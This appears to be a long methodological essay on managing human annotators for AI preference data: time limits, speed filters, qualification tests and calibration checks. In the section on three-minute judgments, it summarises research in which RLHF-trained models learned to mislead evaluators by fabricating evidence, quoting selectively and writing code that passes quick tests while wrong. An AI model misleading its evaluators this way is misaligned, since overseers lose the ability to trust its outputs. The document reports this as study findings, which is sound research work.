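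Only the "exactly 30 seconds" rule produced a clear gain, and only among the Americans. This rule hid the article after 30 seconds but also stopped people from answering sooner. Since a time limit alone achieved so little, the compulsory reading time is the likelier cause. Even this gain is uncertain, because the untimed experiment used 40 articles, which gives each kappa a standard error of roughly 0.1. Kappa among the Americans also varied erratically between neighbouring viewing times, from 0.60 at 21.5 seconds to 0.54 at 25 and 0.61 at 30.

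Maddalena also tested whether many quick judgments are better than a few slow ones. Each article received 150 seconds of viewing in total, divided in ten different ways, such as 25 people looking for six seconds each or three people looking for 50 seconds each.

| Division of 150 seconds | Kappa, United States | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people, 6 seconds each | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 5 people, 30 seconds each | 0.61 | 0.50 |
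| 3 people, 50 seconds each | 0.48 | 0.49 |

A time limit in the middle of the range gave the best result, as one would expect if reading an article takes some minimum time. Agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena suggests that short limits may suit general topics better.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) tested each participant under every time limit, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Forty-eight participants, nearly all students, each judged 120 newspaper articles, half of which were relevant. Each article disappeared when time ran out, but participants could still answer.

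| Limit | Average time taken | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

With more time, accuracy rose only slightly, and the rise could be chance (P = 0.18). The fall in wrongly accepted articles is very unlikely to be chance (P < 0.001). People in a hurry accepted a few more relevant articles but also more irrelevant ones, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The thesis says participants became more liberal when they had more time, but its own rates show they became stricter. Its formula for strictness leaves out the usual minus sign, which reverses the interpretation.

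Extra time also improved sensitivity (d′) less than the evidence model predicts. In the model, d′ grows with the square root of time, so it should have risen from 1.12 to about 1.54 as the average time taken rose from 9 to 17 seconds. It reached only 1.29, perhaps because the opening of a news article reveals most of its subject.

Shortening the text worked better than shortening the time limit. When Rahbariasl replaced the full article with a paragraph-long excerpt, the average time fell from 14.9 to 10.6 seconds and accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for full articles. But the software that picked the excerpts was trained on official relevance judgments, and a preference project wouldn't have comparable judgments for new responses. An excerpt could also leave out the one sentence that makes a response wrong.

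We can infer little from these experiments about how long annotators need to compare two long answers. A reader can often tell an article's topic from its first lines, but may have to read to the end and check a source to find a false claim. The pattern of errors is more likely to apply to these comparisons. A hurried annotator may accept a response that mentions all the right things, even if it gets them wrong.

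A project can find its own time limit by measuring an *error–time curve*. The project gives annotators gold items under several time limits in random order and plots the error rate against the time allowed. For a choice between two responses, the error rate starts at about 50%, when nobody has time to read, then drops steeply and levels off. Setting the limit well before the curve flattens lowers accuracy, and setting it long after adds paid time with no benefit. Multiplying the time at which the curve flattens by an hourly wage gives a fee per task that doesn't penalize careful work.

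### Three minutes for a long passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied judgments much closer to those in preference work. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers and a language model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the right answer. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model worked, and they could run their own tests. Each group judged output on 250 questions from models before and after those models were trained on feedback.

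The training barely improved the models' answers, but it made people much more likely to accept wrong ones. The table gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Approval predicted from people's untimed judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
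| Reading | Approval predicted from public comparisons of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues gave every reader three minutes and every programmer ten. They never varied these limits, so the study can't show how much time pressure contributed. The limit was tight for readers, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 3,750 words, which would take over 15 minutes at an ordinary reading speed. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they would have made more per hour by hurrying. They still used the full three minutes both before and after training, so pay per task evidently doesn't make everyone rush.

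The results also don't show that hurried labels taught the models to mislead. The reward in the first row came from people who were told to do their best and had no time limit, yet the false positive rate rose just as much as in the second row. When the researchers rewarded the models for being right, wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was that people approved some wrong answers even when they had plenty of time.

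Time pressure may still have made the evaluators easier to fool, because the trained models did well against quick checks. In a pilot, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and looked for lines likely to crash. After training, the models' programs had fewer obvious flaws of this kind, were harder to read, and often passed every test an evaluator tried. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and quoted the passage selectively.

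More time alone might not have helped. If people accept 65% of wrong answers, the evidence they gathered in three minutes must on average have favored the wrong judgment. In the formula, v is then negative, so spending more time on the same evidence makes accuracy worse. To benefit, readers would have needed to use the extra minutes differently, for example by reading the passage instead of rereading the argument. An experiment could test this by randomly giving evaluators three or 20 minutes to judge outputs from before and after training. If the rise in false positives were smaller with the longer limit, time pressure would be partly responsible.

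### Timers on commercial projects

Most of what is known about time budgets on commercial projects comes from annotators. The three-minute deadlines for checking Bard's answers are an exception, since they appear in internal documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2023. Six contract workers also told Bloomberg that their work had grown in amount and complexity over the previous year, as quoted in OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. They checked answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, and were not required to have expertise in them.

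According to Popular Science, one of these tasks gave annotators a user's question, the chatbot's response, and a few sentences from the response with their sources. The instructions warned that the response might misrepresent its evidence or add to it. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, an annotator could read about 720 words once in three minutes. If the sources were longer than that, annotators had to skim them or trust the response.

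Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a later report based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, found that many had an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those who did felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union campaigns for these workers and ran the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Hourly workers may also have an incentive to work slowly, because only 30% of respondents were paid for time when no tasks were available, and finishing early could mean waiting unpaid for the next task.

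Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that a Google spokesperson told the Guardian, which had interviewed the company's raters, that their feedback helps Google measure how well its systems work but doesn't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, hurried judgments would distort Google's measurements instead of its training data. That could still matter if Google uses those measurements to decide which version of a model to release.

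Apart from the documents Bloomberg saw, the evidence about these limits is testimony rather than measurement. An annotator who says three minutes is too short may be right, but confirming it would require repeating the same tasks with more time.

Some recent tasks take far longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who took work with the data company Mercor and had to install monitoring software before starting. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote sample requests for a chatbot, an ideal response to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging responses. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. A limit measured in minutes makes no sense for work like this. The reviewers need a time budget too, and checking a list of criteria properly may take almost as much thought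 as writing it.

### Minimum times and filters for fast answers

Annotators who answer too quickly are a concern in most projects. A project can set a minimum time for each task or filter out fast answers afterwards. Both methods need a threshold, and reading speed gives a rough one. At 240 words a minute, two 400-word responses take about three minutes and 20 seconds to read. Someone who answers in under a minute would have had to read more than 800 words a minute, so they have almost certainly skimmed or skipped something.

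Maddalena's results give some support for minimum times. The compulsory 30 seconds helped, and in the untimed experiment, agreement was best among judgments that took between about five and 25 seconds. The fastest and slowest answers were worse. The slowest may have come from people who had trouble with the article or had stopped to do something else.

A minimum time doesn't ensure that annotators read the responses, though. They can open the task, look at another browser tab until the button becomes active, and then pick the longer response. The minimum also wastes careful annotators' time when one response is obviously better.

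Speed filters delete good labels along with bad ones, because speed alone is a poor indicator of quality. Among the Setswana annotators, speed didn't predict agreement at all. When one response is plainly better, a careful annotator may need only a few seconds.

This example shows how much a filter's design matters. Of 1,000 labels, 100 are guesses by one careless annotator, 90 of them made in under a minute each. Careful annotators supply the other 900. They label 45 obvious pairs in under a minute each with 98% accuracy, and they are 75% accurate on the other 855. The value of a dataset is the number of labels multiplied by (2p − 1)², where p is the average accuracy of the labels.

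| Policy | Labels kept | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 222 | None |
| Delete every label given in under a minute | 865 | 211 | −5% |
| Delete all labels from the annotator who is usually too fast | 900 | 246 | +11% |

Deleting individual fast labels makes this dataset worse because it removes the careful annotators' surest judgments. Reviewing each annotator's overall pattern identifies the guesser and keeps those judgments. Deleting fast labels would be easier to justify if the careless annotator always chose the longer response, since a consistent bias does more damage than guessing. It would also do less harm if it spared fast answers that other annotators agreed with.

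### What response time reveals about a preference

A fast answer from a careful annotator contains information that the label alone does not. The version of the evidence model in which annotators stop when they are convinced explains why. Suppose an annotator chooses once the evidence for either response reaches a level a. Then:

chance of choosing the better response: p = σ(2av/s²)

average time to decide = (a/v) × (2p − 1)

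The first line has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with 2av/s² as the difference between the two responses' scores. Dividing 2p − 1 by the average time gives v/a, the strength of the preference relative to how much evidence the annotator requires. Choices and times together therefore measure preference strength more directly than choices alone.

The benefit is greatest for strong preferences. In this example, s is 1 and a² is 100 seconds.

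| Score difference | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 76 seconds |
| 4 | 98% | 48 seconds |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 25 seconds |

Annotators would make nearly the same choices for score differences of 4 and 8, so a project would need very many labels to distinguish the two from choices alone. Decision time, however, falls by about half when the difference rises from 4 to 8. Developers can use decision times without asking annotators to rate the strength of each preference, which takes extra effort and depends on how each person uses the scale.

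Real response times are much harder to interpret, because they also include reading, looking things up and interruptions. A long pair takes longer whatever the annotator thinks of it, and some people read twice as fast as others. *ResponseRank*, the 2025 paper that also describes the MultiPref dataset, therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, and uses them to rank preferences by strength rather than to measure strength in seconds. Its response-time tests used simulated times, so they show that the method can work if people behave roughly as the theory assumes.

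Tiredness could make that assumption false. If a tired annotator settles for half the usual evidence, their average time in the middle row falls from 48 seconds to 19, and their accuracy drops from 98% to 88%. A training method that equates speed with strength would wrongly treat these labels as the most certain in the dataset, along with labels from someone who clicks at random.

A hard maximum can also make response times uninformative. Wen and colleagues' readers all used the full three minutes, so their times couldn't have distinguished an easy question from a difficult one. To learn from response times, a project should set any maximum well above the usual time, record when annotators are inactive, and compare each time with the same person's times on pairs of similar length. It should also check that each annotator's fastest answers are accurate on gold items before giving fast answers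 extra weight.

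## Screening, training and qualification tests

Caps and time budgets limit how much annotators do and how fast they work. Onboarding determines who the annotators are and what they consider a good response. It has three parts, which call for different methods.

*Selecting* means choosing people for what they can already do, such as reading closely or spotting a bug in a program. *Teaching* means making people better at the task, for instance by showing them how to check a claim against its source. *Aligning standards* means getting capable people to apply the same priorities. Two careful readers may agree that one response is more accurate and the other more useful, but still choose differently until someone tells them which quality matters more.

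A candidate who matches 65% of the researchers' choices on a qualification test may be careless, inexperienced, or of a different opinion, so the score alone isn't enough to decide what the candidate needs. A project that rejects everyone with that score loses some people who needed only an hour's practice or a short conversation.

### OpenAI's summarisation project

In OpenAI's 2020 project, annotators read a Reddit post and chose the better of two short summaries. The researchers wanted to avoid repeating the failure of OpenAI's previous work on summaries, in which annotators had favoured text copied from the original and often disagreed with the researchers. The resulting model wrote summaries that the annotators rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

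According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers first did many comparisons themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed their disagreements. They then drafted instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge.

Recruits began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why immediately after making their own choice. To stay, they had to reach a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers. The speed requirement makes sense because the project paid by the hour. The researchers kept giving feedback after training and dismissed the lowest performers.

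The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The researchers had no firm rules for weighing one quality against another, and expected annotators to learn this through practice and feedback.

The researchers measured agreement on summaries from one of their smaller models, for which they had the most labels of their own. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error two points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error four points). The difference could easily be chance, so trained annotators probably matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another. Across the whole project, annotators' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient people on the hardest comparisons, to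 about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest.

The researchers' own disagreement limits how well anyone can score. If they share a standard, the earlier formula for repeated choices puts each researcher's accuracy at about 84%, so a perfect annotator would match any one researcher only about 84% of the time. If they hold different standards, there is no perfect score.

The earlier finding that leaving out annotators with lower agreement rates did not help the reward model does not necessarily count against selection, because those annotators had already passed the minimum and removing them also made the dataset smaller. By the rule from the discussion of session caps, if existing labels are 73% accurate, a small batch of extra labels helps as long as it is more than 61.5% accurate. Even the project's weakest annotators seem to have been above that level.

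Hiring is a different decision because the project hasn't yet paid for the labels. A label's value is (2p − 1)², where p is its accuracy, so a label with 85% accuracy has a value of 0.49 and one with 73% accuracy has a value of 0.21. If two such candidates work equally fast for the same wage, the more accurate one is worth more than twice as much.

### How other projects screen and train

InstructGPT's annotators dealt with a much wider range of requests, some on sensitive subjects. Candidates took a screening test, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* divides into four parts:

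- They flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI compared their flags with the researchers'.
- They ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured agreement with the researchers.
- They wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI included the last question because it wanted a team that could recognise offence to many different groups but could not legally hire people based on their demographics. It used soft cut-offs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and a score of six out of seven for writing, and made the final choice subjectively.

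Other projects have combined testing and teaching in different proportions. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how about 200 annotators in the United States learned to rate responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Safe RLHF, which collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, hired annotators through a data company. *MENLO* (2025) measures how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages.

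| Project | Test or trial | Teaching | Standard for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Paid practice on shared comparisons | Immediate feedback with reasons | Minimum speed and agreement |
| WebGPT | Paid trial of a few hours | Video and detailed instructions | Researchers checked the work by hand |
| InstructGPT | Four-part screening test | Onboarding, instructions and a shared chat room | About 75% agreement, and 6 out of 7 for writing |
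| HelpSteer | English assessment, then a test on 35 responses | Introductory course | No published pass mark |
| Safe RLHF | Test against the researchers' answers | Two guides with examples | 90%, which about 70 of 200 candidates reached |
| MENLO | Practice tests for four qualities | Live sessions with the researchers | 80%, with retraining for those below it |
| Community Alignment | Ten practice tasks with attention tests | Annotators could ask questions during practice | 85% of attention tests passed in each group of 500 |

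A higher pass mark may reflect a test with clearer answers rather than a more demanding project. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, a 90% pass mark would have excluded nearly everyone, including the researchers. Safe RLHF could require 90% only if its test was more clear-cut. Its annotators' work included deciding whether a response fell into any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation or animal abuse. That question is often easier to settle than which of two adequate summaries is better. The team also found that annotators struggled to judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness, and wrote its guides to explain the distinction. For example, a refusal of an innocent request may be harmless but unhelpful.

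A qualification test's content matters more than the score. MENLO's practice tests used English examples, so passing them shows that an annotator understands the guidelines, but not that they can judge tone in Thai or Swahili. *PLLuM* (2025), a project on Polish language models, gave external candidates sample annotation tasks and admitted only those whose labels agreed closely enough with the experts'.

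Community Alignment, Meta's five-country dataset, asked annotators for their personal opinions, which couldn't be marked right or wrong, so the researchers tested attention instead. One test prompt asked for a school science essay, and the four responses were an essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. Annotators also explained their choices in writing. Auditors graded a sample of these explanations, and at least 85% had to be of medium or high quality before a group could begin the main work.

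These checks measured groups much better than individuals. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, or about one per person, so few people could fail two during training, the number that led to removal. A group of 500 would take about 470 tests in total, enough to estimate the group's pass rate to within about three percentage points. Over the whole project, including later checks, the team removed more than 350 people, equal to about a tenth of the 3,603 in the dataset.

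The fullest account from 2026 is in *ORCA*, a benchmark for translating data science code rather than a preference dataset. Annotators first took a multiple-choice quiz on databases and programming libraries. Those who passed attended a workshop on setting up the tools, writing good tests and avoiding common mistakes. They then translated sample programs, wrote hidden tests for them and explained their reasoning, and senior reviewers spot-checked the results. The quiz avoids training people who lack the basic knowledge, and the sample programs test the others on what the workshop covered. A preference project could use the same sequence, but its reviewers couldn't verify annotators' opinions by running code.

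*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a study of hate speech on TikTok that recruited eight people, gave them a 50-item qualification test and kept six. The study then included the test items in the data it used to evaluate its models. An outside expert later relabelled 120 items and agreed with the annotators' majority label on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The labels were evidently good, but how much the test improved them is unknown.

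Most published research doesn't report whether annotators were trained. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks but mentioned annotator training for only 18.7%. Some training may have gone unreported, so the second figure is not an estimate of how often annotators are trained. Studies gave fewer details when annotators evaluated models than when they helped build datasets.

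### Whether selection or teaching does the work

These projects selected and taught the same people, so we can't tell from their labels which of the two helped. Hata and colleagues, whose analysis of nine million annotations found steady accuracy over months, also ran an experiment on part of this question, testing whether annotators become more accurate when they have to meet a higher standard.

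In one experiment, 1,134 people on Mechanical Turk judged whether short descriptions fitted parts of images. Each task had 58 descriptions, including three attention checks with obvious answers, such as whether "a very tall sailboat" fitted a picture of a woman in a white dress. The researchers randomly assigned each person an acceptance threshold of either 96% or 70% correct on their last 30 checks. They showed some people their current score and the threshold, and told the others only whether each task had passed.

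| Acceptance threshold | Average accuracy, score visible | Average accuracy, score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the threshold (P = 0.45) nor the visible score (P = 0.13) significantly affected accuracy, but they did affect who kept working. Of the 267 people who had the higher threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped once their score fell below 96%. Almost everyone who had the lower threshold and could see their score continued after falling below 70%, and many brought their score back above 96%.

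The high threshold probably drove away many people who were good at the job. A threshold of 96% on 30 checks allows only one mistake. Someone with a true accuracy of 97% would fall below it 23% of the time, and someone at 94%, the average in a pilot, would do so 54% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that a stricter threshold doesn't make people more accurate at easy work. It is weaker evidence about difficult comparisons, because accuracy was already so high that it had little room to rise. The analysis also included only people who had completed more than five tasks, which left out those who quit earliest. Most importantly for onboarding, the experiment didn't test teaching, because a score shows annotators that they are making mistakes but doesn't explain them.

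Hata and colleagues' second result supports selection more directly. They predicted each person's final accuracy at writing questions and answers about images. Assuming everyone would match the overall average of 87.8% gave a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. Using each person's average over their first five tasks cut the error to 3.4 points. If accuracy differs between people but changes little for each person, a project can gain a lot by identifying accurate workers early.

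Each of the five tasks contained 14 question-and-answer pairs, for a total of 70 judgments, which would take nearly 12 hours at WebGPT's average of ten minutes per comparison. The researchers tested their prediction only on people who went on to complete at least 200 tasks, so the results don't show how well five tasks would predict the performance of all applicants.

There is also some evidence, though less direct, that teaching helps. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people produced better work after receiving feedback or reviewing their previous work. In their own data, many annotators improved over the first few tasks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that people quickly find a strategy that gets their work accepted and then keep to it. If so, feedback may work best in the first hour, before habits form, and steady performance later doesn't mean that teaching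 is useless.

OpenAI's experience also fits this view, since its annotators agreed with researchers more closely once the company began training them intensively. But OpenAI changed its models and how it collected data at the same time, and it dismissed weak performers, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

A project could separate the effects of screening and training by admitting everyone above a low bar and giving them all the same practice comparisons. A randomly chosen half would see the researchers' reasons after each comparison. Testing everyone on new pairs would then show how much annotators had learned from the explanations. The project should count people who leave during practice in the results of the group they started in. Otherwise, if the explanations led weak annotators to quit, the higher average score of those who stayed would look like the result of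 learning.

### How often a short test gets it wrong

Selection also depends on how well a test measures people, and short tests measure them poorly. Take a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 16. If a candidate gives the expected answer with probability p each time, their chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

Here k is the number of expected answers, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 20. For a candidate who is right 73% of the time, the five terms are 0.167, 0.107, 0.048, 0.014 and 0.002, which add up to a 0.34 probability of passing, or about one in three. A candidate who is right 85% of the time passes with probability 0.83, so the test rejects about one in six such candidates.

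The table compares this test with longer ones that have the same 80% pass mark.

| Candidate's true accuracy | Passes 20 items | Passes 50 items | Passes 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 65% | 12% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 73% | 34% | 17% | 7% |
| 85% | 83% | 88% | 93% |

A twenty-item test is long enough to exclude people who guess but too short to separate very good annotators from ordinary ones, which is usually the purpose of a high pass mark.

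Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 60 are 73% accurate and 40 are 85% accurate. About 20 of the weaker candidates and 33 of the stronger ones pass the 20-item test. That rejects 47 people but raises average accuracy only from 77.8% to 80.5%. About four weaker candidates and 37 stronger ones pass the 100-item test, which raises the average to 84%. But at five minutes per comparison, testing everyone takes 833 hours with the longer test, compared with 167 hours with the shorter one.

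A cheaper plan is to use a short test with a low pass mark to remove people who are guessing, then judge the rest on their early paid work. The project pays for that work anyway, and errors in judging annotators shrink as the labels accumulate.

Retakes make a short test more lenient. If everyone who fails can try again with new items, an annotator with 73% accuracy has a 56% chance of passing without having learned anything. When projects retrain people who fall below the pass mark, as MENLO did, scores will tend to rise on the second attempt whether or not the retraining helped, because many of those who failed were unlucky.

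All of these figures assume a reliable answer key. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of summaries, so a researcher taking a 20-item test marked against a colleague's choices would fail about two times in three. Choosing items on which several researchers independently agree avoids this, but it again favours easy questions. A project can partly solve the problem by using several researchers' answers and giving partial credit where they are split.

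### Tests that select for the researchers' views

A qualification test's answer key can be consistent and still reflect one group's taste. The test then selects annotators who share that taste, and a longer test does so more effectively.

Suppose all the candidates are equally careful, but half prefer short responses and half prefer long ones. The researchers prefer short ones. On 15 of the 20 test items, length doesn't matter, and all candidates match the researchers' answer key 85% of the time. On the other five, the choice depends on length, so candidates who prefer short responses still match the key 85% of the time, but those who prefer long ones match it only 15% of the time.

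Candidates who prefer short responses have an 83% chance of passing, while those who prefer long ones have a 9% chance. If the pool is evenly divided, about 90% of those who pass will prefer short responses. Even if only two items depended on length, that share would be 60%. A project cap would not correct this, just as it would not correct a habit shared by one vendor's annotators. The selected annotators would also agree with one another more often.

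It is uncertain how strongly screening selects for like-minded annotators. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while the unscreened annotators who also ranked its finished models agreed 77.3% of the time. If the test had mainly picked out like-minded people, one would expect the screened group to agree more. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two groups may have judged different material, and part of the screening was designed to find people who knew about different cultural groups. OpenAI's researchers still acknowledge that the training aligned the model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" and not with human values in general.

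Safe RLHF notes a similar risk in checking finished work. Its researchers accepted batches that matched their own judgments at least 90% of the time, partly because requiring complete agreement could have introduced more of their biases.

A good reply to this objection is that some tasks have a standard that annotators need to learn. OpenAI defined its 2020 task as producing summaries that the researchers judged to be good, and hired annotators because the researchers didn't have time to make every comparison. In Coyne's terms, these annotators stood in for the designers. Similarly, WebGPT's annotators had to judge whether the sources supported a claim, not whether it was true. A well-informed person might mark a true but unsupported statement as fine, and would need correcting.

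Standards can also change within a project. InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone who disagreed with the researchers about a helpful but slightly inaccurate answer could have been right under one set of instructions and wrong under the other, so even an annotator with good judgment had to know which set applied.

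A project may have no agreed standard for some questions, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often has no true answer to check against. Chalkidis quotes Meta's account of its Llama 2 assessment, which tested candidates' understanding of Meta's guidelines, their reading and writing, and their "alignment with our sensitive topics guidelines". Whether that last part selected people for their opinions depends on what Meta asked, because a candidate can correctly apply a rule about political content while disagreeing with it. Chalkidis adds that the passage describing the tests is about people who wrote example responses, so it's unclear whether preference annotators took them.

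A project can reduce the bias by setting a pass mark only for test items about facts or written rules, which have correct answers. Researchers can record the answers to questions of taste without scoring them, and use them to check that the people they hire have varied preferences. Community Alignment came close to this approach, since it rejected people for inattention and poor explanations but told them to give their own opinions.

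Tests of background knowledge also avoid asking for opinions. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, annotators answered ten questions per paper about the concepts needed to follow it, and an AI model marked the answers. The researchers point out that others could adjust the criteria to recruit beginners or experts, which is useful for testing whether an explanation works for people who don't already understand the subject.

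### Who leaves during onboarding

Some candidates leave before the project selects or rejects them. The study of research videos set its threshold partly to keep enough annotators. In Hata and colleagues' image experiment, the strict threshold changed the workforce mainly because people chose to stop.

Pay affects this decision. OpenAI paid recruits for their training on summaries and for WebGPT's trial period. A test of 20 comparisons at WebGPT's pace would take each candidate more than three hours, and if it were unpaid, almost half of the candidates in the earlier example would get nothing in return. People who can't afford that risk are likely to drop out first, whatever their ability. Paying for the test also gives the project a reason to keep it short.

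Language and software can exclude people too. Community Alignment collected labels in five languages but gave all instructions in English and asked for written explanations in English so that the vendor's managers could check them. The researchers think this may have made it harder to recruit people with less education outside English-speaking countries. Annotators over 55 had serious trouble with the software, needed help by video call, and often finished late or not at all. The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance them by education as planned.

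The annotators who stay longest can differ from the rest in ways the project did not select for. Hata and colleagues surveyed 305 of the annotators who had completed at least 100 tasks. Of these, 72.8% were women, and the group was older than the platform's workers in general. A project that records who starts onboarding, who passes and who leaves can find out when its mix of annotators changes and whether the test, the pay or the software is the cause.

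## Calibration items and checks during the work

A qualification test measures an annotator's judgment on the day they take it. Weeks later, the same person may be skimming, or the whole team may have started to favor longer answers. Projects mix check items into the paid work to detect such changes.

### Four kinds of check item

| Check item | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses |
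|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold | Annotators judge an item with a known answer without knowing that it is a test | Careless or inaccurate work | Errors on pairs that are harder than the gold items |
| Visible gold | Annotators see the right answer after giving their own, ideally with the reason | Misunderstandings, which it can also correct | Mistakes in the answer key, which it passes on |
| Shared calibration items | Many annotators judge the same item | One person judging differently from the rest | A fault or change that everyone shares |
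| Repeated items | The same annotator judges an item twice | Guessing, and drift if the changes lean one way | A bias that stays the same |

Each kind of check misses something, so a project needs more than one. Gold items also become less useful with reuse. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, note that if the pool is small, annotators meet the same questions again and flag them as tests. Shared items are less prone to this problem because they need no answer key and a project can keep adding new ones.

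### OpenAI's shared pool and drift check

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison, so agreement between annotators couldn't be measured for most of the data. About 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a pool shared with other annotators. The researchers used agreement on this pool as a crude measure of quality and could show annotators the cases on which they had disagreed.

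The researchers occasionally judged comparisons themselves too, partly to check how reliable each annotator's confidence was. Annotators answered on a nine-point scale that recorded how sure they were that one summary was better. For each annotator, the researchers estimated the confidence level above which that person would agree with them 80% of the time. They used only labels above these levels to choose between reward models, but kept low-confidence labels in the training data because even those improved the reward model.

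To detect drift, the researchers included the same type of comparison in most batches. One summary came from an early model that hadn't been trained on human feedback, and the other was a reference summary from the original dataset. If annotators' standards stayed the same, they should have preferred the model's summary about as often in each batch. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

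This check takes little effort, and if the posts are new, annotators have no earlier answers to remember. But it detects a change in standards only if the change favours one type of summary over the other. If both types were about the same length, for example, annotators could have started to prefer longer summaries without changing the rate. Opposite changes in two annotators' standards would also cancel out. Small changes are hard to detect. If each batch contained 300 of these comparisons and annotators preferred the model's summary 40% of the time, the rate would have to change by about eight percentage points between two batches to stand out from chance.

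Testing organisations use a related method called trend scoring, in which scorers mark a set of old responses again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes two common ways to choose the set: taking equal numbers of responses at each original score, or keeping the original proportions of scores.

This choice can make preference data appear to drift. Suppose an annotator picks the longer response 70% of the time and changes 32% of their answers when they see a pair again, equally often in each direction. A project repeats 50 pairs in which they chose the longer response and 50 in which they chose the shorter. The second time, they will choose the longer response in about 65 of the 100 pairs. The share has risen from 50% to 65%, although the annotator's standard hasn't changed. Repeating a random sample of pairs avoids this, because the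 share would stay at about 70%.

### How calibration can bias the labels

Annotators learn from check items even when the items aren't meant to teach. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the mix of right answers in training questions affects later judgments. People on Mechanical Turk sorted product search results into "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" and "Spam". For example, a phone case was "Not Matching" in a search for the phone itself.

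Le and colleagues randomly divided 255 people among five versions of a task, which differed only in their training questions. Each person first had to complete 20 training questions, with an explanation of every mistake, and then saw five more for every 20 results they judged. Outside the training questions, "Not Matching" was the right answer for 83% of the results.

| Training answers that were "Not Matching" | Average accuracy per person | Share of "Not Matching" results that people labelled correctly |
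|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

People who saw "Not Matching" more often in training used it more often afterwards. Based on a calculation from the published averages, they applied it to roughly 64% of results in the first group and 75% in the last. Individual accuracy was highest when the training mix resembled the real one. But accuracy is a poor guide here, because someone who labelled everything "Not Matching" would have scored 83%, better than the average in any group.

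Le and colleagues recommend an even mix because the majority vote was most accurate (87.7%) in the group with 47% "Not Matching" answers, compared with 85.0% in the group with 84%. The evidence for this is thin. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 600 results, so the gap would be 16 results. Only 25 and 17 people passed the training in these two groups, and differences between individuals could easily produce that gap.

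A more reliable advantage of an even mix is that it exposes people who always give the same answer. They would get 84% of the training questions right in the most lopsided version but only 47% in the most even one.

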